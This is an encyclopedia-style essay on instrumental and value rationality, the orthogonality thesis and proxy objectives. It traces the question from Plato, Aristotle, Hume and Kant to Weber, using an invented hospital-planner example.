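# Instrumental and value rationality, and why a capable optimiser can serve any objective

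## Means, ends and the claim that skill is neutral between them

Instrumental rationality is skill at choosing effective means to ends taken as given. A chess player who finds the winning move shows this skill, as does a burglar who finds the one unlocked window. The sociologist Max Weber distinguished it from value rationality, which is acting from conscious belief in the worth of the act itself, whatever its prospects of success. People can be very skilled at getting what they want, as the burglar is, without wanting anything good. Philosophers have disputed since Plato how far this skill can be separated from wanting good things.

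Much of the dispute is about the neutrality claim, which is that capability, meaning how well a person or system predicts, plans and acts, does not favour one final goal over another. If the claim is true, great ability in a person, company or machine is no reason to expect decent aims, and more ability will not correct a bad aim. But proponents mean different things by the claim, and critics often deny something that proponents never asserted.

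### Means, ends and final goals

An end is something an agent sets out to achieve, and a means is whatever helps to achieve it. *Instrumental Rationality*, by the philosopher Jonathan Way, gives the example of someone who decides to give up smoking. It would be rational for this person to stop buying cigarettes and spend less time around smokers, and irrational to do nothing towards quitting.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) gives examples of several ways a means can help bring about an end. Flicking a switch causes the light to come on. Playing one measure is part of playing the sonata, registering for a conference is a precondition of attending it, and vaccination prevents an illness that might have ruined the school year. A means can also have only some chance of bringing the end about.

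Most ends are also means to something else. A smoker stops buying cigarettes in order to quit, and quits in order to stay healthy. The chain stops at a final goal, which the agent pursues for its own sake. Some works, including *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), call this a terminal goal. Gloor (2015) points out in *Means and Ends* that it is easy to mistake a means for a final goal when the two nearly always occur together. A thought experiment that separates them can correct the mistake. For example, if nobody would want a medicine that no longer cured anyone, then the medicine was only a means to health.

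*The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) proposes that a goal, unlike a habit or a reflex, controls rational behaviour and combines flexibly with new knowledge about the world. A commuter whose goal is to reach the office by nine will take another road on hearing that the bridge is shut, while one driving purely from habit will end up at the barrier. Goals are often less definite than the commuter's. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* notes that some are vague and that others have never been put into words, so observers can only infer them from what the agent does.

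### Objectives and optimisers

An objective is the quantity or condition used to score plans against each other, such as profit, votes, games won or minutes of delay. Economists and decision theorists call it a utility function when it gives every outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. An optimiser is a person, institution or machine that searches possible actions for those that score highest on an objective.

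An objective may differ from what the people who chose it ultimately want. When they use it as a stand-in because it is easier to measure, it is called a proxy objective.

In outline, an optimiser comes up with possible plans, predicts what each would lead to, scores the predicted outcomes and takes the plan with the best score. If S is the set of plans it has found and U is the objective, it picks the plan p in S for which U(p) is greatest. Its capability depends on the size and quality of S and the accuracy of its predictions, while U alone determines what it aims at. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "intelligence" in this restricted sense in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". A simple planning program makes a good first example because the line between skill and aims is sharp there. The line is harder to draw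 in people, since their skills usually develop around the things they care about.

### A hospital planner

Suppose a hospital uses a program to choose among three plans for running its wards for a month. Plan C closes the most files because it discharges people who are still sick.

| Plan | Files closed | Patients recovered |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 55 |
| B | 80 | 70 |
| C | 100 | 20 |

Suppose also that the hospital can buy either of two planners. The weak one finds only plans A and B, while the strong one finds all three. Both predict the results correctly, so the only difference in capability is how far they search. The hospital can give either planner one of three objectives.

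| Objective | Weak planner | Strong planner |
|---|---|---|
| Most recoveries | B, 70 recover | B, 70 recover |
| Most closed files | B, 70 recover | C, 20 recover |
| Fewest recoveries | A, 55 recover | C, 20 recover |

If the objective is recoveries, both planners choose B. The managers, though, may well prefer to count closed files, which are already in the computer and normally rise with recoveries. Of plans A and B, the one that closes more files also cures more people. The weak planner therefore still chooses B when it maximises closed files, and nobody watching the ward could tell that its objective was wrong. Given the same objective, the strong planner finds and chooses C, which closes 20 more files than B but leads to 50 fewer recoveries.

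An optimiser can go wrong in two different ways. It fails at a task when it misses an available plan that scores higher on its own objective. The weak planner fails in this sense when its objective is closed files, since it closes 80 when it could have closed 100, and this failure protects the patients. An optimiser succeeds at the wrong task when it finds the plan that scores highest on its objective, but that plan is bad by the measure the people in charge cared about. The strong planner does this when it closes every file that any plan could close. A manager reading the discharge figures might call the program stupid but would find no bug, because its prediction and search both worked. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) describes the general pattern: intelligence accepts a goal and optimises within it, and it can be unimpaired when the fault is that nobody asked whether the goal deserved optimising.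 More skill helps an optimiser that is failing at its task, but in this hospital it also leads the optimiser to succeed at the wrong one.

For comparison, the bottom row of the table shows planners that minimise recoveries, an objective no hospital would choose. The weak planner chooses plan A, which yields 15 fewer recoveries than B. The strong one finds C, which yields 50 fewer, so the more capable planner again does more harm. The strong planner scored on closed files does exactly as much harm, although its score omits recoveries rather than penalising them.

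The numbers are invented and show only that such a case can arise. Had plan C closed 100 files and cured 90 people, the strong planner would have been the better choice under the closed-files objective too. How often the plans that only a strong optimiser finds resemble the original plan C is a separate, largely empirical question.

### Three readings of the neutrality claim

On the possibility reading, any final goal can be combined with any level of skill. The hospital planner is a small example, since it runs the same search whichever column of the table supplies the score. Bostrom defends this reading as the orthogonality thesis, but qualifies it with "more or less" because a very simple system might not have room for a very complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Orthogonality Thesis*,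 excludes goals that nobody could pursue, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd.

Yudkowsky's main argument that skill is neutral between ends is a thought experiment. If aliens offered a million dollars for every paperclip, people would have no special difficulty working out how to make a great many. They would need to know how many paperclips a policy would yield and whether another policy would yield more. These are questions of fact, and an agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could answer them just as well with nobody paying. The argument is good, but it only concerns what some possible agent could be like, and Yudkowsky says explicitly that not every design can take every goal.

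The evaluative reading concerns criticism and holds that reason cannot rank final goals. A goal may be cruel or odd, but it is never irrational in itself. Fehige (2001), in *Instrumentalism*, writes that the choice of means "can be more or less rational, but our ends themselves can't." A defender of this reading can still criticise the hospital's plan C, because closing files was never anyone's final goal and the plan is a terrible means to recoveries. Final goals are also open to some criticism, because an agent usually has several and they can conflict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason* gives the case of someone whose desire for leisure gets in the way of a career that matters more to that person. Here a defender can say that the leisure should give way. But the defender cannot call an agent unreasonable for having a single final goal and pursuing it consistently,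 even if the goal is that as few patients as possible should recover. Followers of Kant reject this view, since they think that reason itself requires people to choose in accordance with the moral law.

The practical reading holds that a skilled agent is equally easy to build, or to find, whatever its goal. Richard Ngo's forum post *Distinguishing claims about training vs deployment* gives a more exact version, in which making an intelligent system consists of two subprocesses. One builds in the intelligence and the other builds in the goals, and each can vary greatly without much affecting how well the other works. The hospital example gives some reason to doubt this. If the computer logs each file as it is closed, while counting recoveries takes a follow-up examination of each patient, then both planners are possible, but one that maximises closed files is much easier to make than one that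 maximises recoveries.

### How the readings come apart

Someone can accept the possibility reading and reject the evaluative one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a madman whose strongest desire is to set off a nuclear war and who knows which button will do it. His intention to press the button is perfectly coherent, and his choice of means is faultless. But anyone who thinks that some ends are worth pursuing and others are not, whatever people happen to desire, will say that he ought not to press it. Bostrom similarly argues that even if there are objective moral facts that any fully rational agent would grasp and be moved by, a machine could have superb instrumental rationality and still lack whatever further faculty it needs to grasp them.

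For the same reason, a capable agent with a dreadful goal is not evidence that all goals are equally good. The *Orthogonality* supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* illustrates this with a fable about birds that feel it is correct to have a prime number of stones in the nest. One bird explains to another that an alien which steers towards something else is not disagreeing with them about whether thirteen is correct. Likewise, the strong planner that minimises recoveries computes a different number without judging the value of recovery.

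The opposite combination is also coherent, though fewer people hold it. Reason might have no authority over final goals even though some law of nature ties high capability to a narrow range of them. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a forum essay critical of how people use Bostrom's thesis, observes that science could conceivably discover a causal property of intelligence that predicts something about motivation. Such a law would refute the possibility reading, at least for physically possible minds, without showing that those goals were more reasonable than others.

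Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks or wants. Getting from there to a denial of the possibility reading takes several further steps. The forum essay *If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false* sets out some of them, arguing that intelligence tends to bring true beliefs, that it therefore tends to bring true moral beliefs, and that moral beliefs constrain final goals. A moral realist can reject any of these steps. Even if they all hold, they show only that capable agents tend to be good, and a capable agent that is not good could still exist.

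The difference people most often overlook is between the possibility reading and the practical one. Bostrom notes in a footnote that the thesis does not imply that it would be "practically easy" to give a superintelligent agent some arbitrary goal. Elsewhere in the paper he in effect denies the practical reading, saying that an AI which only counts grains of sand would be easier to create than one with human-like values. *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (2024) says that a species that worked towards its own extinction is possible, but that natural selection would be very unlikely to produce one. The forum essay *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* accepts that a brilliant paperclip maximiser is possible, but argues that training, competition and self-modification would tend to eliminate such minds.

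*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) makes a similar point without the concession. It argues that the paperclip scenario is highly unrealistic because evolved intelligence is value-laden from the start, since what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This is a serious point about how minds come into being, so it counts against the practical reading. It doesn't count against the possibility reading, because the hospital's planner never had to survive in order to develop its abilities.

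The two readings are not completely independent. If skilled agents were equally easy to build whatever their goals, every such agent would have to be possible, so the practical reading implies the possibility reading. Equal ease does not mean equal likelihood, however. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* points out that if a system with humane goals were as easy to build as any other, most developers would presumably build that one, and the practical reading would be good news. The same essay reports two small polls about what the orthogonality thesis implies. In one, 14 of 16 respondents chose the answer that intelligence and goals have no relationship or an extremely weak one. In the other, which was worded differently, 10 of 13 chose answers about theoretical possibility, though a commenter had by then argued against the statistical answer. Samples this small cannot show how common the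 confusion is, but the first group may well have read into Bostrom's thesis a claim about likelihood that it does not contain.

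## Reason and ends from Plato to Kant

The observation that a skill serves bad ends as readily as good ones goes back at least to the fourth century BC, when philosophers in Athens were asking whether justice is a skill. In the first book of Plato's *Republic*, Polemarchus says that justice means giving people their due, which he takes to mean helping friends and harming enemies. Socrates compares justice with medicine and navigation and asks what it is useful for in peacetime. Polemarchus settles on keeping deposits of money safe. Socrates replies that the boxer who is best at landing blows is also best at guarding against them, and that whoever knows best how to ward off a disease also knows best how to spread it undetected. By the same reasoning, a just man who is an expert at guarding money is also an expert at stealing it, a conclusion that leaves Polemarchus saying he no longer knows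 what he meant.

Neither speaker believes that just people are a kind of thief, so something in the argument must be wrong. The most likely mistake is the assumption that justice is a skill like the others. A skill enables someone to do a thing or its opposite, but part of the reason people call a man just is that they know which of the two he will do.

Plato takes the argument further in *Hippias Minor*. Hippias, a travelling teacher who boasts that he has mastered many arts, holds that the truthful man and the liar are opposites. Socrates asks him about three times 700. Hippias could give a false answer every time if he wished, while an ignorant man who meant to lie might say 2,100 by accident. The most reliable liar about arithmetic is therefore the best arithmetician. Similarly, a runner who runs slowly on purpose is better than one who cannot help it, and a doctor who harms patients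 on purpose knows more medicine than one who harms them by mistake. Socrates then gets Hippias to agree that justice is a power of the soul, a kind of knowledge, or both. It seems to follow that the better soul is the one that does wrong on purpose, and that the person who does this, "if there be such a man", is the good man. Hippias refuses to accept this, and Socrates admits that he cannot either.

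The examples are convincing as long as "better" means more able. The paradox arises when Socrates applies the word in that sense to a whole person. Aristotle avoided it by saying that goodness is not an ability, since it includes how someone chooses to use abilities. Plato's Socrates is famous for a different answer, that nobody does wrong on purpose, and the words "if there be such a man" allow for that.

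In *Metaphysics*, Aristotle explains why a skill can produce opposite results. Heat can only heat, but medicine can produce either health or disease. A skill rests on an account of what something is, and the same account covers its absence, so a doctor who understands what keeps a body healthy also understands what would make it ill. Aristotle adds that medicine concerns health by its own nature and disease only incidentally, because disease is the removal of health. This qualification is about what defines medicine, and a doctor can still use medicine to harm a patient.

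Later in the same book, Aristotle concludes that desire or will must decide how a skill is used. Dry straw has to burn when a flame meets it, but a doctor who meets a patient does not have to do anything in particular. If medical skill acted automatically, it would have to heal and harm at the same time, which is impossible. In the hospital planner, the objective has the role that Aristotle gives to desire or will.

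In *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle calls the neutral part cleverness, the ability to do whatever achieves one's goal. He praises it when the goal is noble and calls it "mere smartness" when the goal is bad. A clever bad man who achieves his goal has deliberated correctly in one sense, but has got himself a great evil. Practical wisdom includes cleverness but also requires a good end, so nobody can have it without being good. This distinction also deals with the paradox about Hippias. Aristotle says that in the arts someone who errs willingly is preferable to someone who errs unwillingly, but that in practical wisdom and the virtues he is worse.

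Aristotle therefore accepts something close to the possibility reading of the neutrality claim, at least for cleverness and the range of ends that people actually have. He rejects the evaluative reading because he thinks wickedness deceives people about what is best, which is the premise their practical reasoning starts from. But he doesn't expect more calculation to correct the mistake, because he thinks virtue makes the aim right, and pleasure or pain can ruin a person's ability to see what to aim at. So a philosopher can believe that there is a truth about the human good and still deny that cleverness leads to it.

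### Whether knowing the good is enough

In Plato's *Protagoras*, Socrates argues that nobody who knows the better course willingly takes the worse. On this view, a doctor who poisons a patient for an inheritance knows medicine but not the good, because he wrongly thinks the money is worth more to him than acting justly.

Socrates's claim that knowledge of the good is irresistible implies that very capable agents will be good only if becoming capable also brings that knowledge. The poisoner has medical knowledge, and it makes him no less dangerous. Someone could agree with Socrates and still think that a brilliant doctor, general or planner might never come to know the good, so his claim does not by itself contradict the view that skill is neutral between ends.

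Ordinary experience also seems to count against him. People take another drink while saying, apparently sincerely, that they will regret it in the morning. A defender can reply that they do not fully know it at that moment. But if we take every lapse as proof that the person lacked real knowledge, then "knowledge" means knowledge that someone acts on, and his claim is true by definition.

Aristotle agreed with Socrates that the virtues require practical wisdom, but denied that they are simply forms of knowledge. He thought people have some bravery or self-control by nature, and that without reason these traits can do harm, much as a strong man who cannot see will fall heavily. He also says that "intellect itself" moves nothing and that only thought aimed at an end leads to action. Two thousand years later, David Hume made a similar claim central to his theory of action, but dropped Aristotle's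 view that a person's ends can be mistaken.

### Hume on why reason alone moves nobody

The Scottish philosopher David Hume published *A Treatise of Human Nature* in 1739 and 1740. Two short sections contain most of what later writers on means and ends took from him. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, Hume attacks the belief that people are virtuous when their reason defeats their passions. Mattey's *Notes on Hume's Treatise* traces that belief back at least to the fourth book of Plato's *Republic* and names the Stoics as its most prominent champions. Hume uses "passions" to mean all desires and emotions, including mild ones. He tries to prove that reason alone can never move anyone to act, and that it can never oppose a passion in directing the will.

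Hume begins by dividing reasoning into two kinds. One deals with relations between ideas, as in arithmetic, and yields proofs. The other deals with matters of fact, above all with what causes what, and depends on experience. Proofs by themselves, he argues, never lead to action. A merchant adds up an account to learn what sum will settle the debt, so the arithmetic matters only because of what the payment will bring about.

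Hume argues that knowledge of causes affects what people do only by directing an impulse that comes from somewhere else. Someone who expects pain from a thing feels averse to it, and the aversion spreads to whatever seems likely to cause that thing. When beliefs about the causes change, the action changes too. But people don't care that one thing causes another if they are indifferent to both. A sailor who learns that a west wind brings rain will do nothing about it unless he minds getting wet or has some other use for the fact.

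Hume infers that reason cannot restrain a passion. Only an opposing impulse could do that, and if reason could supply one by itself, it could also produce an action by itself, which he has just ruled out. He concludes that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". The "ought" is puzzling, since the argument would show at most that reason cannot be anything else.

Hume then gives a separate argument about truth. A belief is a kind of copy, which can fail to match what it represents. Any conflict with truth or reason is a mismatch of this kind. A passion, he says, is not a copy of anything. A man's anger no more refers to another object than his being more than five feet tall does, so it cannot contradict the truth.

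Hume's comparison of anger with height is a poor one, because people are usually angry at someone and about something. A wish for a patient to recover certainly refers to the patient. But Hume can give up the comparison and keep most of his conclusion. If the patient dies, a belief that the patient would recover was false, but the wish was only unfulfilled. Hume's opponents have to show that a desire can be mistaken in some other way, for example because its object is not worth wanting.

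Hume allows that people may loosely call a passion unreasonable in two cases. The passion may rest on a belief in something that does not exist, as when someone fears a burglar in an empty house, or the person may choose means that will not achieve the end. In both cases he thinks the judgement is at fault and not, strictly speaking, the passion. Once the person sees the error, the passion ends without a struggle. A man who wants a fruit because he expects it to be delicious stops wanting it when someone convinces him that it isn't.

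Where neither error is present, Hume holds that a preference is not contrary to reason. In his best-known example, someone who would "prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of my finger" makes no mistake of reason. Nor does someone who chooses total ruin to spare a stranger the slightest unease, or who prefers what he admits is the lesser good. The examples are not all selfish, since the second is absurdly generous and the third is imprudent. In the hospital case, a manager who chose plan C believing it would cure the most patients would be making an error about means, but one who chose it knowing it would cure the fewest, and wanting that result, would be making no error of reason on Hume's view.

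If all this is right, Hume must explain why people so often feel that their reason is at war with their passions. He answers that some passions are calm. Benevolence, love of life, kindness to children and a general wish for good things can guide a person for years without noticeable agitation, and because reasoning feels calm too, people mistake these passions for reason. They call it strength of mind when calm passions prevail over violent ones. This explains the feeling well, but it does not rule out that reason sometimes does overcome a passion.

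### Hume on morals, and on "is" and "ought"

The argument so far assumes that reason can discover only proofs and causes. Hume's opponents thought it could also discover right and wrong. In *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, Hume replies that moral convictions affect what people do, as when someone holds back from an act because it is unjust. Reason alone cannot do this, he argues, so moral convictions cannot come from reason alone. Hume himself says the only way to avoid this conclusion is to claim that reason alone can move people, and a rationalist will claim that it can.

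Hume also argues that immorality is not a kind of factual error. Suppose a man sees a fruit at a distance, wrongly thinks it is delicious, and then chooses the wrong way of reaching it. Hume says these are the only two kinds of mistake possible in action, yet nobody blames the man for either. If error made actions wicked, it would make no difference whether the error concerned an apple or a kingdom. Immorality cannot consist in mistakes about right and wrong either, because there must already be a right and wrong to be mistaken about.

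Some rationalists held that wrongness is a relation which reason can perceive, as it perceives that one number is larger than another. Hume asks them to consider an oak killed by a taller tree that grew from its own acorn. The young tree has the same relation to its parent as a murderer has to the father he killed, yet nobody thinks the tree wicked. To the objection that the murderer chose to kill, Hume answers that a choice is only a different cause of the same relations. This answer is too hasty, because the son knows whom he is killing and the tree knows nothing, and a rationalist could well include such knowledge among the relations that matter.

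Hume's next argument bears most directly on the possibility reading. Even if moral relations existed and every rational being could perceive them, it would be "one thing to know virtue, and another to conform the will to it". The rationalists he has in mind said that moral truths bind every rational mind, including God's. To prove this, Hume says, they would have to show that perceiving the relation necessarily moves all such minds, however different they are otherwise. This turns the Socratic claim into a question about causes. But people learn what causes what only from experience, and they have no experience of all possible minds.

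Hume then argues that the wrongness of an act is found in the observer's feelings. In his example, an observer who examines a wilful murder from every side finds motives, intentions and thoughts, but no further fact called vice until he looks inward and finds a feeling of disapproval. Hume compares vice and virtue to colours and sounds, which the science of his day regarded as perceptions in the mind and not qualities of objects. He still thinks morality is important, and remarks that nothing concerns people more than their own feelings of pleasure and unease.

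In the section's last and most famous paragraph, Hume says that writers on morality reason for a while about what is or is not the case, then suddenly start saying what ought or ought not to be. Since "ought" expresses a new relation, they should explain how they derived it from premises that did not contain it, a derivation that seems to him "altogether inconceivable". For example, from the fact that plan C leads to fewer recoveries than plan B, nobody can deduce that the hospital ought to reject plan C without another premise, such as that hospitals ought to cure people. Hume does not say here that nobody could supply or justify such a premise.

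### Four theses that go under Hume's name

Later writers have credited Hume with at least four different theses, and it is possible to hold some of them without the others.

| Thesis | What it claims |
|---|---|
| On motivation | Beliefs never move anyone to act without the help of a desire |
| On practical reason | No final goal is contrary to reason |
| On is and ought | Premises that only describe facts never entail a conclusion about what ought to be |
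| On moral belief | Moral judgements come from feeling and do not report facts that reason could find in the act |

The possibility reading of the neutrality claim does not strictly need any of the four theses. Suppose the thesis on motivation is false of human beings, so that anyone who believes cruelty is wrong is thereby moved to avoid it. The file-counting planner would still be possible, because its search does not require beliefs about cruelty. Critics of the possibility reading have to prove that every sufficiently capable mind must form true moral beliefs and be moved by them. Hume's remark about knowing virtue without conforming to it challenges that claim even if there are moral facts.

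The thesis on motivation makes the possibility reading more plausible, since it implies that knowing more about the world is not enough to give an agent a particular goal. But it does not establish that reading. Even if every capable mind needs desires in order to act, some law of psychology might ensure that those desires are kind. Sinhababu (2009) discusses a stronger version of the thesis, on which reasoning can change what someone desires only by drawing on desires the person already has. Sinhababu observes that without this addition, reason looks more like the master of passion than its slave. If the stronger version holds for all minds, an agent with no desire that bears on other people's welfare could not be argued into caring about it. The agent might still come to care in some other way, as people do through illness, friendship or growing older.

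The evaluative reading, however, is the same claim as the thesis on practical reason, and the other three theses are not enough to establish it. Even if no "ought" follows from an "is", reason might grasp some truths about what ought to be without deducing them from anything else. Even if every action requires a desire, some desires might still be unreasonable. The thesis on moral belief comes closer, because it removes one kind of fact by which reason could condemn a goal, but a goal might still be irrational because it is imprudent. The evaluative reading also does not require the thesis on moral belief, since someone can hold that cruelty really is wrong and that a cruel person who knows this is wicked but not irrational.

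None of the four supports the practical reading, which is a claim about how easy agents are to build. Hume's arguments don't address that question. His description of human nature suggests that the claim is false of people, since he thinks they are born with benevolence and kindness to children. He also holds that only experience can show which things go together, so he would presumably have wanted the claim tested by experiment.

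### Whether Hume thought that reason requires the means

Hume is reputed to have let reason choose the means and left the ends to passion. Millgram (1995) notes in *Was Hume a Humean?* that writers on practical reasoning use "Humean" as a synonym for "instrumentalist", although Aurel Kolnai, an earlier critic of instrumentalism, attributed it to Aristotle. Millgram argues that Hume was a sceptic who thought there was no such thing as practical reasoning, rather than an instrumentalist.

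In a variation on the fruit example, a man wants a fruit, knows he can reach it only with the ladder at his feet, has nothing better to do, and leaves the ladder where it is. An instrumentalist says the man is being irrational. But he has no false belief about the fruit or the ladder, and Hume says a passion can be unreasonable only when a false judgement accompanies it, so by Hume's standard the man has done nothing against reason. *Hume and instrumental reason* likewise concludes that Hume's arguments rule out all practical reason, including instrumental reason. It adds that the arguments still work when restated with assumptions that modern instrumentalists share, so these instrumentalists cannot dismiss the problem as an eighteenth-century one. Hubin (1999), in *What's Special About Humeanism*, regards Humean theories as descendants of Hume's and says that Hume himself seems to have had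 no theory of practical rationality.

Hume might reply that the man under the tree could not exist. In his account, people who desire an end automatically come to desire whatever they believe will bring it about, so a man who leaves the ladder alone cannot want the fruit very much. Korsgaard, in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, objects that such an account cannot explain how the principle of taking the means guides anyone, because people can follow a rule only if they could also break it, and this reply implies that nobody ever breaks this one.

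Korsgaard also concludes, more broadly, that there can be no requirement to take the means to one's ends unless there are also principles about which ends to adopt. *Practical Nihilism* describes her strategy as an attack on two fronts. Instrumentalism lies between nihilism, which recognises no practical reasons, and Kant's view, which recognises reasons that do not depend on what anyone wants. Korsgaard argues that whatever justifies the step from nihilism to instrumentalism also justifies the further step to Kant's view, and that every objection an instrumentalist makes to Kant has a counterpart that a nihilist can make to instrumentalism. This is a serious challenge, but instrumentalists can reply that being disposed to take the means is part of having an end, and that nothing similar forces anyone to have one end rather than another.

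*Hume and Practical Reason* (2013), by contrast, defends a non-sceptical interpretation of the passages in which Hume disparages "philosophical reason". *Hume and humeans on practical reason* distinguishes writers who look to Hume for a general account of reasons for acting from those who take from him a defence of a certain practical character. On the second approach, Hume could criticise the man under the tree as feeble or foolish without saying that he had acted contrary to reason.

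Part of the disagreement is about the word "reason". Modern philosophers mostly discuss reasons in the plural, meaning considerations that count in favour of an act. Dorsey (2008), in *Hume's Internalism Reconsidered*, gives the example of being able to save millions of people from terrible poverty with very little sacrifice. Hume, by contrast, was writing about a mental faculty that discovers truth and falsehood. The fact that this faculty moves nobody does not imply that nothing counts in favour of saving the millions.

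The sceptical interpreters seem to be right on the narrow question, since Hume twice limits the errors of reason to false judgements. This matters for the evaluative reading, because anyone who holds that reason requires us to take the means to our ends, but places no requirements on the ends themselves, will have to defend the first claim without relying on Hume. It matters much less for the possibility reading, because a planner can be good at finding means whether or not anything obliges it to use them.

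### Kant on skill and the moral law

Immanuel Kant agreed with much of this picture of skill but thought it left out the most important use of reason. He opens *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) by saying that only a good will is good without qualification. He argues that intelligence, courage and persistence can become extremely harmful when the will that directs them is bad. So can self-control, which ancient philosophers had praised unconditionally. A scoundrel's coolness makes him "far more dangerous" and also more abominable in people's eyes than he would have been without it.

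Kant's remark about danger is a claim about effects, and it applies to the strong hospital planner as well as to the scoundrel. A calm thief does not give himself away as a hot-tempered one does. The remark about abomination is a moral judgement on the man, and it does not obviously apply to a planning program. A reader can accept the first remark without sharing Kant's view of what makes a person detestable.

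Kant calls the rules for achieving a given end imperatives of skill. They specify what someone must do to reach the end, whether or not the end is good. The instructions a doctor needs to cure a patient and those a poisoner needs to kill one are "to this extent of equal worth", because each set serves its purpose perfectly. Kant observes that parents do not know what aims their children will have in later life, so they teach them skills that will be useful for all sorts of aims. They are so anxious to do this, he says, that they commonly neglect to teach their children to judge which aims are worth having.

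An imperative of skill is one kind of hypothetical imperative, a command that applies to people only because of something they want. Kant thinks all such commands rest on one principle, that whoever wills an end also wills the indispensable means within his power, in so far as reason governs what he does. He thinks this follows from what it is to will an end. For example, it takes geometry to discover that the way to bisect a line reliably is to draw two arcs from its ends, but someone who knows this and fully wills to bisect the line must also will to draw the arcs. Because the principle holds only in so far as reason governs a person, it allows for people who will an end but not the means, such as the man under the tree. Kant can call them irrational, which Hume apparently could not. They can also resolve the conflict by giving up the end, because a hypothetical imperative never obliges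 anyone to keep it.

Kant thinks all human beings have one end in common, happiness, but he argues that the idea of happiness is too indefinite to give reason a fixed standard for judging other ends. Wealth may bring envy and worry, and a long life may be a long misery. People would have to know everything to know for certain what would make them happy. Prudence can therefore provide only advice, for example that moderation and politeness usually turn out well.

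A categorical imperative would be a command that holds regardless of what anyone wants. Kant argues that the idea of such a command is enough to show what it must contain. Since it can't depend on any particular end, it can require only that a person's principle of action, which he calls a maxim, be fit to serve as a law for everyone. The command is therefore to act only on maxims that one can at the same time will to be universal laws.

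Kant illustrates the test with a man who needs money and considers borrowing it on a promise to repay that he knows he won't keep. If everyone in difficulty made such promises, nobody would believe them and the man could not get his loan, so his maxim defeats itself when it becomes a law. Another man is comfortably off and sees no reason to help people in trouble. A world in which everyone thought like this could exist, and Kant even suggests that it might be better than one full of talk about kindness. But the man cannot will such a world, because he may one day need help himself.

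Philosophers have long disputed whether the test gives the right answers. The case of the comfortable man looks especially weak because it seems to appeal to his own future needs, and a categorical imperative was meant not to depend on such considerations. Kant would reply that the conflict lies within the man's will and doesn't depend on predicting what will benefit him. But the structure of the theory matters more here than its details. If any categorical imperative is valid, the evaluative reading is false, because reason can reject an aim without appealing to another of the person's aims. Kant agrees that nobody can derive morality from facts about human nature or the circumstances of the world, which is close to the thesis on is and ought, but he rejects the thesis on practical reason.

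Kant's view still allows a capable agent to pursue any end, at least if "capable" means skilled in Kant's sense. He says that people experience the moral law as a command because their wills do not necessarily follow it. A perfectly good will would need no commands. A scoundrel falls short of full rationality as Kant understands it, but he may plan very well, and nothing in the *Groundwork* suggests that planning even better would reform him.

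Kant also admits that experience cannot show that anyone has ever obeyed a categorical imperative. A man who keeps an inconvenient promise may have acted from a hidden fear of disgrace, and no observer could rule this out. Kant therefore had to argue without examples that such a command is possible, and he found this hard. In *How We Can Be Free*, Korsgaard (2024) says that he made different attempts in the *Groundwork* and the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788). She says that Kant never doubted that the categorical imperative is a principle of practical reason, but that he was troubled by the question of how pure reason could move people to act on it. Hume had denied that reason has this power.

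## Max Weber's two kinds of rational action

Hume and Kant disagreed about what reason can require of people. Max Weber (1864–1920), a German lawyer and economist who became one of the founders of sociology, mostly stayed out of that dispute. He wanted to explain why people in different societies act as they do, so he needed to describe how people behave when they believe they have a duty, whether or not they really have one. His main classification of action is in *Economy and Society*, which he left unfinished when he died. The first part came out in English as *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization* (1947).

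### Ideal types

Weber's classification consists of ideal types, which are deliberately simplified models of conduct or institutions, purer than any real case. "Ideal" implies no approval, so there could be an ideal type of a swindler. To explain a lost battle, for example, a historian can first work out what a commander with good information and sound reasoning would have done, then explain why the real commander acted differently. Weber's possible explanations include false information, strategic errors, bad logic and temperament. He warns that most people act from habit or impulse and are at best vaguely aware of what they mean by their actions, so fully conscious action is a marginal case.

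### The four types of action

Weber's classification covers social action, meaning action that takes account of how other people behave. In his example, two cyclists who collide by accident are not acting socially, but they are if they try to avoid each other or trade insults afterwards.

Traditional action comes from long habit. For example, a family visits the grandparents every Sunday because it always has. Weber puts much of this conduct on the border of meaningful action because it is almost automatic. Affectual action comes from what someone feels at the time. A man who hits somebody for insulting him a moment ago is acting this way.

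Value-rational action comes from a conscious belief in the absolute value of some way of behaving, "entirely for its own sake and independently of any prospects of external success". Weber's examples are people who do what they think duty, honour, beauty, a religious call, personal loyalty or a cause requires, whatever the consequences for themselves. A witness acts this way if she refuses to lie in court even though the truth will ruin her and will not change the verdict.

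Weber calls the remaining type *zweckrational*, from the German for "purpose", and translators often render it as "instrumentally rational". A person acting this way weighs the end, the means and the side effects. For example, a farmer thinking of borrowing money for a tractor compares it with hiring more workers, considers how the debt would affect the family's other plans, and asks how much a bigger harvest matters relative to those plans.

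In both value-rational and affectual action, the point lies in the act itself and not in a further result. But a value-rational person has clearly formulated an ultimate value and plans consistently around it. A man who kills his brother's murderer in a rage acts affectually, whereas a man who waits ten years and does it because family honour requires it acts value-rationally. Weber adds that value-rational people feel bound by their value as if by a command. This resembles obedience to Kant's categorical imperative, but Weber requires only that they feel bound, whether by the moral law, beauty or loyalty to a chief.

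An observer often cannot tell from outward behaviour which type of action someone is taking. Kalberg (1980), in *Max Weber's Types of Rationality*, gives the example of Prussian civil servants who started work punctually at eight because they believed in an ethic of duty. Officials elsewhere worked the same hours out of custom or to avoid losing their jobs. Some businessmen joined Calvinist sects only to get a reputation for honesty, which brought them customers.

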